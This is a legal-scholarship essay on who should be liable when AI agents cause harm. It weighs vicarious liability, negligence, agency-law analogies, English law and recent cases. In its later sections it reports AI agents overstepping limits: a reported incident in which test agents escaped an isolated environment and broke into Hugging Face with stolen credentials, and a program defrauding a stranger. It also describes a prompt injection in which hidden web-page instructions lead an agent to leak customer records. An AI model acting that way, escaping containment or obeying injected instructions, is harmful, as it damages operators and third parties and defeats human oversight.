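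Ramakrishnan objects that some firms that contribute to an accident are not principals in any plausible sense. A testing company might do its job very badly, or a data supplier might provide poor material for fine-tuning, but the program does not act on behalf of either. It also does not act for its developer once a stranger has downloaded it and runs it on his own computer. A duty of reasonable care can apply to all these firms without a court having to identify a principal.

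### Strict liability or negligence?

Lior argues for strict liability because software has no money and its victims usually cannot protect themselves. The principal can train and monitor the software, buy insurance, and decide how much to use it. Under a negligence rule, courts mostly examine how carefully someone carried on an activity, whereas strict liability also gives that person a reason to do less of it, as the example of the deployer with a profit of $8,000 shows. Lior would also drop the scope-of-employment limits, because a program has no private life and so never acts for itself.

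Ramakrishnan disputes that last step with an example in which a user tells a program to buy party supplies, and the program defrauds a stranger in an unrelated exchange while doing so. Calling the fraud part of the program's job would strain the ordinary rule. He also thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the program itself behaved reasonably. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If the chatbot made up the answer, a court might compare it to a negligent professional. If it took the answer from a database the developer supplied, the court would have to ask whether it should have trusted the developer. Ramakrishnan calls it absurd for the developer's liability to depend on that question if the developer was careless in supplying the information.

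His main argument against strict liability is that developers might withhold useful capabilities, because they would pay for the harm their models do but would not capture all of the benefit to others. The background-check company is in this position, since its clients gain more than they pay.

He also argues that strict liability gives weak incentives when the possible harm exceeds everything a company owns. In one of his examples, a developer with assets of $5 billion might cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion. A basic safety program costs $10 million and reduces the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent. An advanced program costs $50 million and reduces it to 0.5 percent, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and reduces it to 0.1 percent. The comprehensive program is easily the best for society. But under strict liability the developer can lose only its $5 billion, so it stays with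 the basic program, because the advanced one would cost $40 million more and reduce its expected loss by only $25 million.

Under negligence, the developer might escape liability altogether by being careful enough, and Ramakrishnan thinks this gives it a significant incentive to adopt the better programs. His figures support this for the advanced program but not for the comprehensive one. If a court would accept the advanced program as reasonable care, the developer would spend an extra $40 million to save an expected $50 million in liability. But the comprehensive program costs $190 million more than the basic one, and even complete immunity is not worth that much to a company with $5 billion to lose. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability is not sufficient and that the government urgently needs to regulate the leading developers in advance.

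On the amount of activity, Ramakrishnan replies to Gabriel Weil, another law professor, who argues that negligence law cannot hold a developer liable when no known precaution would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan says that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be negligent, just as a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to use. That is sound as a general account of negligence, but it is close to the argument that Walters lost. The Georgia judge treated liability for releasing a program known to make mistakes as strict liability in effect. Courts may be more receptive to the argument when a model causes deaths than when, as in Walters's case, it invents an accusation that its only reader did not believe.

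Ramakrishnan concedes that existing negligence law has gaps that vicarious liability would largely fill. If a careless developer's sales program defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim, because people generally have no duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss. He would extend the duty of care to cover programs that do what would be an intentional wrong or a crime if a person did it. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from an egregious malfunction alone, and he considers going further by making the developer prove that it was careful. These changes would bring negligence and vicarious liability closer together in practice. He and Lior would still disagree about victims like the last two applicants, who were harmed even though both firms could prove that they had taken reasonable care.

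In October 2024 the American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, launched a project on civil liability for artificial intelligence. Mark Geistfeld, whose work on vicarious liability came up earlier, is in charge of the drafting. The project will produce a set of "Principles", which recommend what the law should be but do not bind courts. The Institute's projects usually go through several years of drafts before its members approve a final text, so courts will probably have to decide many AI liability cases before then.

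## Does the model work if software is not an agent in law?

Current agency law does not cover software. Deborah DeMott, who drafted the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* as its Reporter, warned in 2026 against borrowing its rules too freely for AI. In *A Warning on Agentic AI*, Mik (2026) reviews DeMott's article *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* and mostly agrees with it.

### Software as an instrument

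DeMott regards an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", not as the legal agent of either. How much the software can do without supervision makes no difference. An agent must consent to act for someone else, and software cannot consent because it is not a person. It also has no assets. A pedestrian hit by a careless driver can sue the driver as well as the driver's employer, but nobody can sue the software in a driverless van.

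DeMott thinks that taking some rules from agency law and leaving the rest risks "unmooring legal terminology from the doctrinal specifics that anchor its meaning". One of the remaining rules generally treats a principal as knowing what the agent knows, if the facts are material to the agent's duties. When a tenant tells the building manager about a smell of gas, the landlord counts as knowing about it too. It seems reasonable to apply this rule if the tenant tells the landlord's chatbot. But the chatbot's training data might include a recall notice for that model of boiler, and then the landlord might count as knowing about a defect he had never heard of.

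DeMott sees some advantage in this rule, because it could simplify litigation and make the opacity of AI less of an obstacle to plaintiffs. Mik is more doubtful, because the rule was made for knowledge in human brains, and it is difficult to extract what a neural network "knows" from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The rule would also fit badly with Ayres and Balkin's approach. If the mayor in the newspaper example could win by proving that the chatbot "knew" he had taken no bribes, courts would again be searching the software for a state of mind.

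DeMott does think apparent authority could be useful. In an example from Desai and Riedl, a business lets software handle its sales, and the software sells a product for half its value. The customer cannot see what instructions the business gave. If the business presented the software as able to make sales, and the customer reasonably believed the price was genuine, apparent authority would bind the business to the sale.

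Mik replies that this may be redundant. If the software is a tool, the business is responsible for what it does with the tool, regardless of what authority the tool appeared to have. Apparent authority also assumes that the customer sees two parties, an agent and a principal, and Mik doubts that shoppers would distinguish Amazon from an Amazon shopping bot. The doctrine would be even harder to apply if the software ran invisibly in the background, or if two AI agents were dealing with each other.

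*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, supports Mik on this point. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could apply for the discount after traveling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada denied that it was liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and ordered the airline to compensate him.

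The tribunal did not need agency law to hold Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. But because it found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, it did not have to decide whether a careful airline would also have been liable.

### What does the analogy add?

Ayres and Balkin can easily answer part of DeMott's objection. They say AI programs are like agents, and a program can be like an agent even if it is legally an instrument. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, similarly says he uses agency law as an "analytic lens" rather than applying it directly to AI. He also points out that the Restatement calls computer programs instrumentalities only "at present", which leaves room for a different rule as the technology changes.

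This does not answer DeMott's warning about selective borrowing, which concerns analogies in particular. Ayres and Balkin take over the principal's liability but not the agent's consent or the agent's own liability, so they need a reason from outside agency law for that choice. Their reason is that a company should not be able to reduce its duty of care by replacing people with software. But that principle would be just as persuasive if nobody called the software an agent.

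Kolt gives an example of how a rule borrowed from agency law can go wrong. Under the Restatement, an agent with special skills must meet a higher standard of care. By analogy, an AI built for tax advice should meet a higher standard than a general-purpose chatbot answering the same question. Kolt thinks this higher standard, though it seems fair, could discourage companies such as OpenAI and Google from building specialized products and leave the work to smaller companies whose products are less safe.

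English lawyers have considered AI liability without the agency analogy. On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that, under the statement, nobody can be vicariously liable for the failures of an AI system itself, because the system is not a legal person. An employer can still be vicariously liable if an employee acts wrongfully while using AI.

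Suppose an events company puts up a temporary stand for a free concert, and it collapses onto a passer-by because of a mistake in the load calculation. If an employee made the mistake carelessly, the company must pay, even if it had trained and supervised the employee well. If software made the same mistake, the company would not be vicariously liable. The passer-by would ordinarily have to prove that the company chose or checked the software carelessly, or that the developer built it carelessly. Strict product liability would probably not help, because in England it is unlikely to cover software that is not part of a physical product. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the drafters' conclusion that in other cases "the risk of harm lies where it falls" if nobody was at fault.

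Mik is right that a tool's user can be liable without agency law. But the user is generally liable only for using the tool carelessly, whereas an employer is liable for an employee's carelessness as well as its own. A company that replaces an employee with software therefore reduces its liability, which Ayres and Balkin want to prevent.

English law closes some of this gap with non-delegable duties, which a person remains responsible for even when someone else does the work. Mandagere's *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) describes the statement's example of a hospital trust that buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is part of the care it has undertaken to provide. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the holder of such a duty is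 likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. The statement does not bind English courts, but they will probably consider it. American courts also recognize non-delegable duties and could extend them to AI without treating software as anyone's agent.

The value of the analogy depends on whether a careful company must pay, which Ayres and Balkin leave open. If it must, careful companies are liable under the analogy but not under the tool view. If reasonable care is a defense, the two views mostly lead to the same result in accident cases. The conversion rule would still matter where the law requires a guilty mind, but that rule does not depend on software being an agent.

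The analogy is also less useful against developers. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, observes that *respondeat superior* connects the AI to its deployer, and it is unclear how the rule extends to the company that trained it. Ayres and Balkin deal with this by comparing developers to product designers. Hilbert cites *Mobley v. Workday*, a 2024 federal case about hiring software, as an example of agency law applied to AI. But the alleged agent was Workday, the company that supplied the software to employers, and the court allowed the claim to proceed without deciding it. A company can be an agent in law, so the ruling does not show that software can be one.

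### When software departs from its instructions

The analogy is hardest to apply when an AI does something nobody asked it to do. *Acting with AI* (2026) distinguishes "autonomous drift" from the use of AI purely as a tool, where the ordinary law of defective products and warnings still applies. AI agents are a harder case because the user may not have fully chosen the path that led to the harm, and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it.

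Under section 7.07 of the Restatement, an employee who acts independently is outside the scope of employment unless he intends to serve the employer. Software without intentions can never meet that condition. If a court applied the rule literally, a company could escape liability whenever its AI acted independently, which is when the victim most needs someone to sue.

A court could ask instead whether the AI's behavior was directed at its assigned task. This test would often work, because many departures are overzealous attempts to complete a task. If an employee breaks into a rival's files to finish a market report, he is still trying to serve his employer, and a court could well find that he acted within the scope of his employment. It could reach the same conclusion about an AI that did the same thing.

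The substitute is less helpful when an outsider has interfered. Suppose a company's AI agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and sends the company's customer records to a thief. A human clerk who did this because a forged email fooled him would still have meant to serve the employer, but a bribed clerk would not. The AI was neither fooled nor bribed in the human sense, so its behavior alone does not show which clerk it resembles.

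In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a federal appeals court applied a test that does not depend on intention. A Coast Guard ship was in a floating dry dock in Brooklyn when a drunken sailor, returning from shore leave, opened valves that controlled the water in the dock's tanks. The ship slid off its blocks and hit the dock wall, and part of the dock sank. The court held the government liable even though the sailor was not trying to help the Coast Guard.

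Judge Henry Friendly wrote that an enterprise must answer for "accidents which may fairly be said to be characteristic of its activities". The Coast Guard could foresee that sailors coming back across the dock might damage it, even if nobody could have predicted that one would turn the valves. Friendly added that the government would not have been liable if the sailor had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, because the Coast Guard's activities did not create any special risk there.

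This test suits AI better than section 7.07 does. If AI agents are known to pursue their goals by unauthorized means, the harm those means cause is characteristic of using them. The test would cover Ramakrishnan's example of the program that defrauds a stranger while shopping for party supplies, if fraud is a characteristic risk of such programs.

But *Bushey* may exclude too little harm from liability. Some of the harm a sailor does has nothing to do with his work for the Coast Guard, but a program, as Lior points out, has no life outside its work. Almost any harm it causes could therefore count as characteristic of the business that runs it, which would make the company strictly liable. Many courts would also be reluctant to adopt the test, since most states still consider the employee's motive.

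Agency law generally limits a principal's liability to foreseeable harm, and Kolt is unsure whether this limit is appropriate for AI agents, whose behavior is highly unpredictable. He also quotes the legal scholar Matthew Oliver's warning that if a principal's liability depends on how much control it exercises, operators could avoid liability by failing to control their programs. Kolt suggests asking instead which company was best able to prevent the harm and which has the resources to compensate for it.

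According to the UK statement, ordinary foreseeability can deal with autonomous behavior. Freshfields reports that the statement considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm caused by an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Mandagere reports that it compares an AI to a child. If an adult carelessly leaves matches within a child's reach and the child decides to start a fire, the adult is usually still responsible. As in *Bushey*, the kind of act must be foreseeable, but its details need not be. But this reasoning concerns causation, so a victim who sues for negligence must still prove that someone was careless.

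A lawsuit filed in California on 16 November 2026 relies on the same distinction between the kind of act and its details. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably" but also that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Both can be true if OpenAI could expect its models to do something destructive without knowing what. He also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards for testing, used an environment with exploitable flaws, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had already escaped.

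Bonta is suing under California's unfair competition law and for public nuisance. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since the incident.

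None of these central allegations requires a court to treat the software as OpenAI's agent. They concern OpenAI's own decisions about testing and supervision, which correspond to Ayres and Balkin's ground of liability for careless training, supervision or design. The nuisance claim resembles the "algorithmic nuisance" that Balkin proposed in 2016. There is no dispute about which company was the principal, because OpenAI built the models and was running them itself. The case would be harder if a customer had been running the agents and both it and OpenAI had taken reasonable precautions.

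California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, also bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't make them strictly liable, because they may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability or other people's share of the fault. OpenAI could not defeat a claim simply by saying that its agents had acted on their own, but it could try to show that nobody could have foreseen what they did.

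### Requirements for the software itself

Some scholars think agency law should change to accommodate AI agents. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that the law's current tools are inadequate but lawyers should adapt them rather than give them up. Others would use the law to decide how AI agents should behave.

Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a specification for software rather than applying it to software directly. The specification lists the harms that a designer should prevent and the goals that the software should meet. Agency law limits what an agent may do on the principal's behalf, and software can enforce similar limits through an application programming interface (API), which defines the requests that one program can make of another. If someone's AI agent tries to order a thousand pizzas, the pizza company's system can refuse the order. Desai and Riedl argue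 that such controls are quite different from the way the law disciplines a human agent, and arguably stronger.

Desai and Riedl also find that current methods of training AI to follow human values leave out an agent's duties to be loyal and to avoid conflicts of interest. A travel program that steered its user toward hotels that paid its developer a commission could be disloyal even if it booked a good room. They would include such duties in the training. They would also have AI agents explain their actions before and after taking them, so that users can prevent or correct mistakes.

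These measures could prevent many ordinary errors, but an API restrains only software that goes through it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got in with stolen credentials and an unknown vulnerability. A design specification also does not determine who should pay when the design fails, so it cannot replace liability.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues go further and propose placing legal duties on AI agents themselves. They focus mainly on future systems that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. In high-stakes settings, the law would require developers to design these systems to obey a broad range of laws and refuse illegal orders. Earlier proposals generally assumed that programmers would have to translate a few rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because AI systems can already read laws and reason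 about them with some reliability.

This reverses Balkin's argument in his 2016 lecture that we need laws for the people who use robots, rather than for the robots. But O'Keefe and colleagues describe their approach as a complement to making principals liable. Software has no legal duties to breach, which weakens the analogy with *respondeat superior*. Their approach might fix this, because if an AI agent had duties of its own, a court could find that it had breached them and then hold the principal liable.

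The AI would still have no money, so its duties would not give victims another defendant to collect from. O'Keefe and colleagues rely instead on designing AI not to break the law. They think this is especially important in government, where immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. An agency that replaced its staff with obedient software might face little liability for an unlawful order, and it would no longer have employees who could refuse to carry it out.
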